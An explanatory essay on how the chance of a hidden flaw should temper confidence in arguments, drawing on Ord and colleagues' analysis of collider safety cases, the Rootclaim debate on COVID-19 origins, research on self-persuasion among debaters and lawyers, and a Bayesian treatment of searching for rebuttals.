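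Assuming that one in a thousand papers is flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in three places. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. The theory may be right but the model may leave something out. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Or the calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another was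 written for metric ones.

They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider in New York State. Physicists had put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw the physicists had missed. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to notice if the planet had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original, so the physicists' conclusion still held.

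The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. In the example above it was one in a thousand. If it were one in a million instead, the overall risk would be only 2 in a billion, barely above the report's estimate, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that anything is dangerous.

For moderate probabilities the correction hardly matters. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, an estimate of 10% can't move by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. But the correction pulls very high probabilities down, just as it pulls very low ones up. If someone's argument makes a claim 99.9999% certain, but they see a 1% chance that the argument is worthless, which would leave them 50% sure, they should be 99.5% sure overall.

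Scientists do quote probabilities that leave out the chance of a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat such estimates, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. The chance that somebody has made a mistake is vastly larger than that.

### The Rootclaim debate

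A public debate about the origin of COVID-19 illustrates these problems. The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to answer disputed questions by multiplying likelihood ratios. It concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who had never debated before, took the bet and argued that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people.

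Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) summarises the roughly 15 hours of debate. The two sides chose the judges together: Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology.

Miller's best evidence was that the first officially confirmed patients worked at the Huanan Seafood Market, which sold wild animals. About 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so Miller argued that a virus from a laboratory had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. Wilf relied on the coincidence that the outbreak began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory. Wilf also relied on the virus's furin cleavage site, a part of the spike protein that a human enzyme can cut and that the virus's known close relatives lack.

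Wilf objected that odds like 1 in 10,000 are rarely justified outside well-understood subjects. DNA evidence, for example, can be wrong because laboratories mix up samples and people sometimes plant evidence. If that produces a false match for one innocent suspect in a thousand, the likelihood ratio is about a thousand, even if only one innocent person in a billion would match by chance. Ord and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion.

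Wilf also said that Miller had worked out only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. The 1 in 10,000 has to be compared with the chance that the outbreak would start at that market if it came from animals, which Wilf put below 3%. That alone cuts the ratio from 10,000 to at most 300. Wilf then argued that a busy market full of wet surfaces had at least a 1% chance of hosting the first visible cluster after a leak, which would cut the ratio to at most 3.

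Miller showed a slide that multiplied the odds for about twenty unlikely steps and reached more than 10²⁰ to 1 against a leak. Alexander criticised it for treating related steps as independent. Suppose the Wuhan scientists had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing one odd design for the furin cleavage site and a 1 in 20 chance of adding a second oddity next to it. The chance of both is 1 in 200 only if the choices are independent, and scientists deliberately testing odd designs might well make both.

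In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), Alexander apologised for presenting the slide as even partly serious. Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a leak, to show where the numbers would go without any allowance for human error, and Miller had replied in kind. The follow-up includes the totals that six people reached after combining all their figures:

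| Who made the estimate | Final odds |
|---|---|
| Wilf | About 500 to 1 for a laboratory leak |
| Alexander | About 17 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Daniel Filan, who watched the debate | About 25 to 1 for an animal origin |
| van Treuren, judge | About 300 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Stansifer, judge | About 1,300 to 1 for an animal origin |
| Miller, not meant seriously | About 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for an animal origin |

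The totals span 23 powers of ten. Even without Miller's, the highest and lowest differ by a factor of more than half a million, although these people had heard much the same evidence and used the same rule.

Most of the gap between Wilf and the judges came from one item, the first cases at the market. Wilf counted them as only 2 to 1 evidence against a leak, while the judges counted them as 1,000 to 1 and 2,000 to 1. Rootclaim told Alexander that the whole case for an animal origin stood on this "single leg", and that Alexander's own figures would give a 94% chance of a leak without it. Alexander still thought the market cases were strong evidence.

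The two sides also disagreed about a possible hidden failure in that evidence. Wilf said doctors had looked for patients with links to the market because they already suspected it. If so, the lists and maps of early cases would point to the market even if the virus had come from a leak, just as witnesses at a biased line-up all point to the suspect. Miller answered that the authorities started looking for market links only on 30 December, and that about half of the first 40 or so cases, all from before that date, had such links.

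Both judges decided for Miller, and neither relied mainly on the arithmetic. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words of reasoning before offering a calculation, and doubted that calculating was an appropriate way to estimate the odds. Van Treuren thought such methods made a person's reasoning easier to inspect but not more objective.

Wilf accepted the result of the bet but argued in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024) that the judges had got the answer wrong. He said Rootclaim had made its figures less extreme to allow for error, while Miller had not. When the judges couldn't tell who was right, he said, they ended up with something like an average, which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers. His warning about averaging is fair, though the judges denied that the numbers had decided the outcome. Rootclaim's updated analysis put the probability of a lab leak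 even higher than before. Miller was satisfied with the result and turned down a rematch.

Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and see whether they reached similar answers without comparing notes. That would be a useful test, but five people with the same training could all make the same mistake.

The verdict settled the bet but not the origin of the virus. The World Health Organization (2025) said that its expert panel had not received much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026), who include 23 of the panel's 27 members, write in *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that no one can be certain without more data. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid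 Origins is Unreliable*, disputes an influential paper that used the locations of early cases to trace the outbreak to the market.

*A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2025), by the economist Andrew Levin, reaches the opposite conclusion, multiplying four ratios (2.3, 20, 27 and 12) to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. The last two ratios come from the pattern of early cases in and around the market, so analysts disagree even about which origin those cases support. If there is a 5% chance that some fault makes the whole calculation worthless, someone who began at even odds should end at about 39 to 1, whether the calculation gives 14,900 to 1 or a million to 1.

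The statistician Andrew Gelman declined to say whether Levin was right. In his blog post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), he wrote that the main difficulty is the likelihoods, because it is unclear what counts as data and the hypotheses are not clearly specified. A "lab leak", for example, could involve an engineered virus or a natural one that infected a researcher, and the two would leave different evidence.

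### Whether this justifies doubting everything

Even if any argument may contain a hidden flaw, people can still be confident of some things. Alexander shows how doubting everything goes wrong. Someone could list 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, such as an asteroid strike or a prank by whoever runs the universe, and out of modesty be only 99% sure that each one won't happen. Multiplying those figures gives the sun about a 37% chance of rising.

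This person has made the same mistake as the naive buyer, but with doubts instead of evidence. Much of the modesty comes from the worry that the person's whole understanding of the world might be wrong. That worry is the same for all 100 reasons, so it should count only once.

Ord and colleagues also deny that their argument rules out every action. Dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism either way the two risks cancel out. They accept that some very small probabilities are trustworthy, since lotteries depend on them. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the report's one-in-a-billion figure, the overall risk is still about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

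Evidence can keep adding certainty when it comes from methods that fail in different ways. Suppose the archaeologists stop after five positive clay tests and switch to a method based on the pot's shape. The new method is no more accurate than the clay test and has its own 1% rate of hidden failure, but it fails for different pots. Five results in favour of Britain from each method make it 99.8% likely that the pot is British, compared with 90% for ten from the clay test alone.

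A reader can apply this to a long book by asking what single mistake would undermine several of its arguments. If a historian lists forty events that two ancient kingdoms shared, and all forty depend on two names belonging to the same king, the case built on those events is not much stronger than the evidence that the names belong to the same king.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, shows how scientists can combine arguments that fail differently. Some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to Ord and colleagues, a 2008 study by Giddings and Mangano answered this with three arguments:

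1. Several different physical theories imply that such a black hole would decay almost at once.
2. If it didn't decay, cosmic rays would already have been making similar ones. Those could be harmless while the collider's were dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that a black hole that couldn't decay couldn't do this either.
3. If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first, or they would already have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see.

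Much of the third argument rests on observations of stars, so it could still hold if there were a mistake in the theory of how black holes decay. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of some mistake that undermined all three, the chance of all three failing would be at least 1 in 1,000.

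Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments were much stronger together than any one alone, but they still didn't want the study to settle the question. They called for experts from outside physics to help estimate how likely the safety case was to be flawed. For risk assessments in general, they recommended having one team estimate the danger as objectively as possible and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work in turn.

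## How arguing one side changes what the arguer believes

Ord and colleagues recommended setting up a team whose job is to argue that a danger is real. Experiments suggest that its members would soon come to think the danger more likely. This effect, in which people come to believe a position because they have argued for it, is called self-persuasion. A reader who defends a book to friends may therefore become more confident in its thesis without learning anything new.

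### From wanting a conclusion to believing it

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion influences how a person thinks and can lead them to believe it. Kunda argued that people can't believe whatever they like. They want reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't find any. But the wish affects their search, so they tend to find more reasons for the conclusion than an impartial search would.

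Suppose a teacher assigns law students to represent a motorcyclist who is suing a car driver. They start by asking what shows that the driver was careless, rather than who caused the crash, so they mostly notice evidence of carelessness in the case file and remember things that support it. In experiments that Kunda describes, students who had read that outgoing people do better in life rated themselves as more outgoing than students who had read the opposite. But shy students still rated themselves as shyer than outgoing students did, so what they knew about themselves limited how much their ratings changed.

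Arguing one side also affects when people stop looking for evidence. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people tested their own saliva with a paper strip that never changed colour. Some believed an unchanged strip meant they lacked an enzyme, and others that it meant they were healthy. Those who thought the result was bad news waited longer before accepting it, and more of them repeated the test.

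People also check evidence more closely when it goes against what they want to believe. Kunda had people read an article saying that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, while men's coffee habits made no such difference.

This uneven checking can mislead someone even if every flaw they find is real. Suppose ten independent witnesses saw the motorcycle crash. Five blame the car driver and five blame the motorcyclist. At face value, each account has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the side it supports, but two accounts on each side are worthless because the witnesses were looking the other way, which only a careful check would reveal. Someone who checks all ten is left with three accounts on each side, so the odds are even. The motorcyclist's lawyers check only the five hostile accounts and rightly discard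 two, which leaves five accounts against the driver and three against the motorcyclist. The combined likelihood ratio is 1.5², or 2.25, so they become 69% confident that the driver was to blame.

Checking a surprising result more carefully than an expected one is often sensible, because the surprising one is more likely to be a mistake. The law students can't give that reason, since their teacher chose their side.

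### Whether reasoning evolved for arguing

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. On this argumentative theory, one-sided search is not a malfunction, because a speaker who wants to persuade has little use for the other side's arguments, and the listeners can supply those. Self-persuasion is then a by-product of producing arguments for one side.

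The theory predicts that people reason poorly alone and better in groups whose members disagree. Mercier and Sperber point to a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one in ten people working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of groups.

The psychologist Jonathan Evans replied that reasoning also helps people who have nobody to convince, such as when they imagine how a plan might go wrong before trying it. Reasoning could have evolved for that purpose and still be one-sided, because following up one idea takes less effort than comparing several.

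William von Hippel and Robert Trivers have a rival explanation of self-persuasion. They think people deceive themselves because speakers who believe what they are saying show fewer nervous signs of lying, which makes them better at persuading others.

The argumentative theory also depends on listeners judging arguments fairly, and listeners with a stake in the answer often don't. Experiments on people today can show that they argue one-sidedly, but can't easily show why their ancestors evolved the ability to reason, so one can accept the psychology and remain unsure about the evolutionary explanation.

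If Mercier and Sperber are right, one-sided arguing should do less harm when both sides have to listen to each other. Debating competitions are a demanding test of this.

### Debaters who did not choose their side

People mostly argue for what they already believe, so it is hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. Debating competitions avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person and two online. The 19 motions covered subjects such as geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. After learning the motion and their side, the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not research the topic.

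The researchers surveyed the debaters at the start of the tournament, after each preparation period, and after each hour-long debate. One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of free movement. For this motion, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area. A figure that high would have helped the proposing side. Debaters also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Excluding their own room kept confidence in their own skill from affecting the answer. They also divided some money between a neutral charity and one that campaigned on the issue.

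The researchers rewarded accuracy on the first two kinds of question. A debater's chance of winning a cash prize was one minus the Brier score of their answer, so debaters did best by reporting what they really believed.

The two sides' beliefs differed after only fifteen minutes of preparation. Debaters gave facts that favored their side a probability about 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. The gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance.

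An hour of hearing the other side did little to close these gaps:

| Gap between the two sides | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that one's side would win elsewhere (online tournaments only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations, on a nine-step scale | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the first gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller fall. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments debaters could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they had not ignored their opponents.

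Their political disagreements did shrink. Before the debates, debaters whose politics matched the proposing side rated claims that favored that side about 5 points more likely to be true than other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was about 1 point. Many debaters had just argued against their own politics, and Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing for their own side.

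This is some evidence against the idea that people who each argue one side correct each other. But debaters at a tournament are trying to win, and people trying to agree might respond differently to the same arguments.

The effect lasted at least until the next day. At the end of the online tournaments' qualifying rounds, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates.

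In the online experiment, the researchers also varied the prize for accuracy. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with a prize of 5 euros and 8.1 with a prize of 50 euros, but the gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0. That fall could have been chance, but it is too large to rule out a real benefit from higher stakes.

The adjudicators who scored the online debates answered the same factual questions without having to argue a side. Their winning chances imply an average Brier score of about 0.31, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for the debaters. The questions must have been hard, since both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time.

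Knowing about self-persuasion doesn't seem to protect people from it. The adjudicators, who were experienced debaters, predicted a confidence gap of 7.7 points when the true figure was 7.2, and they overestimated the gap in factual beliefs. More experienced debaters had a smaller gap in factual beliefs, about 4 points compared with 10 for the others, but they were no less biased in their confidence.

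Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. The debaters selected favourable arguments and then failed to allow for having done so. The rest of each gap may come from how they weighed the arguments they had.

Adjudicators gave slightly higher marks to debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. But the evidence for this was borderline, and the experiment could not show whether self-persuasion exists because it helps people win or is only a by-product.

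The effects were real but modest. A 7-point gap between the sides means that a typical debater moved only 3 or 4 points. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory experiments. The earlier estimates may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish striking results and researchers may have picked topics on which people's views shift easily.

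### Litigants and lawyers

Lawyers argue for one side for a living, and their clients bear the consequences if they misjudge a case. Much of the research on bias in legal disputes uses a single case file, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision in Texas. Its 27 pages of testimony and records leave it unclear who was at fault. In a 1993 experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues, 160 students took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the file and predicted what a judge had awarded. The plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', a gap nearly half the size of the actual award of $30,560.

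*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and two others, varied when people learned their role. People who learned it before reading the file showed the usual bias, while those who learned it afterwards, just before negotiating, showed none and settled more easily. This is good evidence that having a side affects how people read, not just what they say later. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment with broadly similar results, though the effects were about half as large.

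As a precaution, a reader can often go through the evidence before taking a side. Litigants usually can't, because they know their side from the start, as people in a road accident know which vehicle they were in.

The same bias appears when the dispute is about law rather than facts. In *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype and Should They?*, Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin surveyed law students after moot-court competitions, where they had argued mock appeals for a side chosen at random. The students, who had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case, overwhelmingly thought the law favoured their own side.

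Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that representing one side biased law students' predictions within 40 minutes. The 391 students argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one representing the government, one representing the defendant, and one playing a Supreme Court justice. Afterwards, 50% of the students representing the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those representing the defendant and 40% of the justices. A class that had received its roles five days in advance was about as biased as the classes that received them on the spot.

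In two of the six semesters, Spamann showed half the students a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among students who got their roles in class but didn't see it. Only 51 students argued a side and then saw the reminder, so the experiment could have missed quite a large benefit.

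Spamann is not sure that a wish to win explains the bias. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner had found that people stay biased after they give up the role, when they no longer have a motive. They had also offered students 100 euros for an accurate prediction in a mock criminal case, but this didn't reduce the bias. Preparing one side may leave people with a story in which everything fits, and they don't re-examine it when the job is over.

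### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Considering the opposite means listing reasons why one's own answer might be wrong. This gives people some specific objections to think about, while a reminder to be neutral gives them nothing new. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that listing such reasons reduced overconfidence about general-knowledge questions.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 49 pairs of business students negotiate a settlement in the motorcycle case. Each pair had 30 minutes, and each student lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. The results counted towards their course grades. In 23 of the pairs, both students read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, then listed the weaknesses in theirs before predicting the judge's award.

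In the other pairs, plaintiffs predicted $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs that had listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676, only one pair in 23 failed to settle, and legal fees were about half as much. Babcock and colleagues had found in earlier work that telling disputants about the bias had no effect, because people expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves.

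With so few pairs, the remaining gap might have been anything from zero to about $17,000. As in Brenner and colleagues' experiment, a smaller gap shows only that the two sides agreed more, not that either was closer to the right answer. But agreement is valuable in itself to people trying to avoid a trial.

#### Practising lawyers with real cases

A similar remedy looked much less promising when researchers tried it on practising lawyers. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), recruited 481 lawyers from 44 US states. Each chose a real case likely to reach trial within a year, named the minimum outcome that would count as a win, and estimated the probability of achieving it. The researchers telephoned after the case ended to learn the outcome.

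The lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance on average and succeeded in 57% of cases. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were furthest off, predicting 65% and succeeding in 52%. The most confident lawyers were the most overconfident, while those who put their chances at 45% or less did better than they expected. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than the rest.

The lawyers may have learned little from experience because they misjudged their own results. In the follow-up interviews, 66% said they had met their goal, and two-thirds of those who had actually missed it were pleased with the outcome.

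The researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to give reasons why they might fail before estimating their chances. Their estimates averaged 64.3%, the same as those of the 269 lawyers who had not given reasons first. Both groups were similarly overconfident at the higher levels of confidence. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a fall of more than about four points, so listing reasons can't have removed all of the seven-point average overconfidence, though it might have removed half.

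The test had some weaknesses. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons gave none. Most of the sample filled in paper questionnaires at training seminars, where the researchers could not control the order of their answers, so some may have settled on a number before thinking of any reasons. When lawyers did give reasons, they mostly blamed the facts of the case or the unpredictability of judges and juries. Only 3% of the first reasons concerned the skill or preparation of the lawyers themselves or their opponents.

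#### The motorcycle case again

Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, reused the motorcycle case with 468 students from twelve US law schools, raising the sums of money by half to allow for inflation. Each student acted as a lawyer for one side, predicted the judge's award and, separately, said what settlement would be fair.

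| How much higher the plaintiff's lawyers' figures were | Without listing weaknesses | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | –$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses seems to have removed the bias from the predictions, but there wasn't much bias to begin with. The original gap of $8,172 was only marginally significant. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a fall this large would happen by chance about one time in fourteen if the listing had no effect.

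The gap in what the students thought was fair hardly changed. This matters because *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that simulated strikes lasted longer when negotiators' ideas of fairness were more biased. Stark and Milyavsky suspect, but did not test, that people need to imagine the dispute from the opponent's position before they change their minds about fairness.

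The researchers also used a standard questionnaire to measure how much each student disliked ambiguity. Students who disliked it more were more biased towards their own side, but the researchers found no sign that listing weaknesses helped them less.

In *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, Jeklic (2023) studied 166 people advising one side of a dispute. Claimants' advisers expected awards 69% higher than defendants' advisers did, and both sides thought their own arguments about 30% more convincing than their opponents'. Jeklic tested three remedies for this bias: warning participants about it, having them consider the other side's perspective, and dialectical bootstrapping, in which people make a second estimate after supposing that their first was wrong and then average the two. The remedies reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

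#### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | 98 business students as litigants | A judge's award | Listing weaknesses | Gap fell by about four-fifths |
| Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues | 481 lawyers with real cases | Their own chance of success | Listing reasons for failure | No change in average confidence |
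| Stark and Milyavsky | 468 law students as lawyers | A judge's award and a fair settlement | Listing weaknesses | Small gap in awards disappeared, gap in fairness stayed |
| Spamann | 391 law students as lawyers | Who would win a legal argument | Reminder to be neutral | No detectable change |
| Jeklic | 166 advisers | A judge's award | Three other remedies | Bias fell but remained |

The difference between factual and legal questions probably doesn't explain much. Of these remedies, only Spamann's was tested on a purely legal question, and it didn't involve listing weaknesses. The practising lawyers' cases were mostly about accidents, contracts and crimes, where the facts are often in dispute, and listing reasons still didn't help the lawyers.

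The business students were about to bargain, but that isn't enough to explain their results either. The gap between the two sides had already shrunk when they made their predictions, before the bargaining started. Expecting to bargain might have made them take the exercise more seriously, but Stark and Milyavsky also told their students they would negotiate later.

The wording of the instructions may have mattered more than the list of weaknesses. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the 1997 instructions also told students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants' and that such gaps led to costly trials. A student who read this could have corrected for the bias without learning anything from the list. Stark and Milyavsky cut one sentence from the instructions because they thought it was too suggestive, and their results were weaker. But the earlier finding that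 warnings alone don't work suggests that the list contributed something.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues think the main difference is that their lawyers had real cases. Lawyers who have worked on a case for months, and whose income and reputation may depend on it, could be more reluctant to lower their estimates than students who received a role that morning.

Another possibility is that the lawyers already knew what was wrong with their cases. Students who have just read a 27-page file may not think about the parts that count against their side until someone asks, much as Brenner and colleagues' participants hadn't thought about the unseen side's arguments. A lawyer preparing for trial has probably worried about those parts for months, so writing them down adds nothing. If so, listing weaknesses should work best early on, before a person has got used to the objections and reconciled them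 with their case.

These studies can't separate the two explanations, because the only practising lawyers who tried listing reasons were also the only people with real cases. Researchers could give practising lawyers a simulated case, or ask them to list the weaknesses of a real case on the day they accept it.

For lawyers who are already committed, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues recommend an assessment from a colleague or mediator with no stake in the outcome. They had not tested whether this improves calibration, and they warn that lawyers may discount an outside opinion they don't want to hear.

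## How much finding or not finding a rebuttal should change confidence

When a reader searches for the best objection to a book, finding a convincing one is evidence against the book's thesis, and finding none is evidence for it. The reader can work out how strong that evidence is by treating the search like a medical test. If a test misses most cases of a disease, a negative result is only weak evidence that the patient is healthy.

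Suppose a reader is 90% confident of a claim. If the claim is false, there is an 80% chance that somebody has produced a rebuttal that seems decisive. True claims attract such rebuttals too, but only 10% of the time. If a rebuttal exists, the reader's search has a 70% chance of finding it. This last figure is the search's detection rate. Out of 1,000 claims like this one:

| | True claims | False claims | Total |
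|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| A rebuttal exists | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| The search finds it | 63 | 56 | 119 |
| The search finds nothing | 837 | 44 | 881 |

Of the 119 claims for which the search finds a rebuttal, 63 are true, so a reader who finds one should lower their confidence from 90% to about 53%. Of the other 881, 837 are true, so a reader who finds nothing should raise their confidence to about 95%.

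Finding a rebuttal that seems decisive lowers confidence only to 53% because the claim started out nine times more likely to be true than false, and the reader is eight times more likely to find such a rebuttal if the claim is false than if it is true. A reader who had started at 50% would fall to 11%.

The detection rate doesn't affect what a found rebuttal means, because it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. It matters a great deal when the search finds nothing:

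| Detection rate | Confidence after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90.6% |
| 40% | 92.7% |
| 70% | 95.0% |
| 100% | 97.6% |

A reader who skims one hostile review and finds it unconvincing may have a detection rate closer to 10% than 70%, so they have learned almost nothing. People tend to stop checking early when they like the result, as the people who tested their own saliva did, so readers who like a claim may often mistake a quick search for a thorough one.

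Searching again helps if the second search could find what the first one missed. Two independent searches that each find 70% of rebuttals would together find 91%. But if the only good rebuttal is in a language the reader doesn't know, repeating the same search would probably miss it again for the same reason.

How much a rebuttal should lower confidence also depends on how often true claims have convincing rebuttals. In a long public controversy, a layperson can probably find one for nearly every position. If 60% of true claims had one, instead of 10%, finding one should lower the reader's confidence only from 90% to 87%.

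Some readers miss a rebuttal because they look only for mistakes in the book and never read the case for a rival theory. McKenzie (1997) simulated this kind of neglect on a computer in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*. Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, and each looks 80% likely when considered alone. Someone who compares them should give each 50%, but someone who considers only the first will stay at 80%. Simulated judges who ignored the rival were 75% confident on average but right 63% of the time, while those who gave it full weight were perfectly calibrated.

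McKenzie also reanalysed experiments in which people diagnosed simulated patients. One group had been neglecting the alternative diagnosis, and encouraging its members to consider it cut their overconfidence from 21 percentage points to 14.

### Why the average result equals the starting confidence

The reader in the example can work out the average result before starting the search. There is an 11.9% chance of ending at 52.9% and an 88.1% chance of ending at 95.0%:

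0.119 × 0.529 + 0.881 × 0.950 = 0.90

The average is the 90% that the reader started with. This holds whatever the numbers are. If C means that the claim is true and F means that the search finds a rebuttal, then:

P(C) = P(C and F) + P(C and not F) = P(F) × P(C | F) + P(not F) × P(C | not F)

The first step holds because the search either finds a rebuttal or doesn't, and the second follows from the definition of conditional probability. In the table, this means that the 63 true claims with a found rebuttal and the 837 without one add up to the 900 true claims. Writers on rationality call this rule conservation of expected evidence.

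The rule allows a rise to be more likely than a fall. This reader will probably gain 5 points, but has a smaller chance of losing 37. The rule also means that finding nothing can raise confidence only if finding something would have lowered it, so a person who plans to dismiss every rebuttal can't count the failure to find a good one as support.

Anyone who expects a search for rebuttals to lower their confidence should lower it now. If a reader thinks that studying the critics would bring them down to 80% on average, they should already be at 80%. The search is still useful because it would show whether this particular claim deserves more or less than 80%.

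The rule also applies to the finding that practising lawyers' average estimate didn't change after they listed reasons for failure. In a well-calibrated group, some estimates should rise and others fall, leaving the average unchanged. The lawyers' continued overconfidence is better evidence that the exercise failed.

People often break the rule. The philosopher Kevin Dorst could predict that reading Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that reading Thomas Piketty's *Capital* would make him less so. On the standard view, he should have allowed for each author's slant and expected no change on average.

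In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable shifts in confidence can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure how to respond to it. Suppose someone is trying to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed as a word. If they find a word, they know the answer, but if they don't, they may wonder whether they missed one, so their confidence should stay close to where it started. Over many such puzzles, their average confidence that there is a word will predictably rise, even though each search can be expected to make them more accurate.

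Failing to find a rebuttal is similarly ambiguous. If the reader in the example fell to 53% after finding a rebuttal but stayed at 90% after finding nothing, their confidence after looking would average 85.6%, so they could predict that looking would lower it.

The standard answer is to treat this self-doubt as uncertainty about the detection rate. A reader who thinks their search is equally likely to have a detection rate of 10% or 70% can use the average, 40%. Finding nothing then raises their confidence to 92.7%, and the average result is 90% again. Dorst objects that the standard theory leaves no room for rational people to doubt whether they have responded rationally. This is a serious objection to the theory, but readers who can roughly judge how thorough their search was can still use the averaging method.

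### When looking is worth the trouble

Searching for a rebuttal can improve a decision even though, by conservation of expected evidence, the search leaves confidence unchanged on average.

Suppose the reader can take a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true and loses $400 if it is false. At 90% confidence, the bet is worth $50 on average. If the reader searches first and refuses the bet after finding a rebuttal, the average rises by about $16, to about $66, because the search catches more than half of false claims. If it caught only 10% of them, the search would be worth only about $2.

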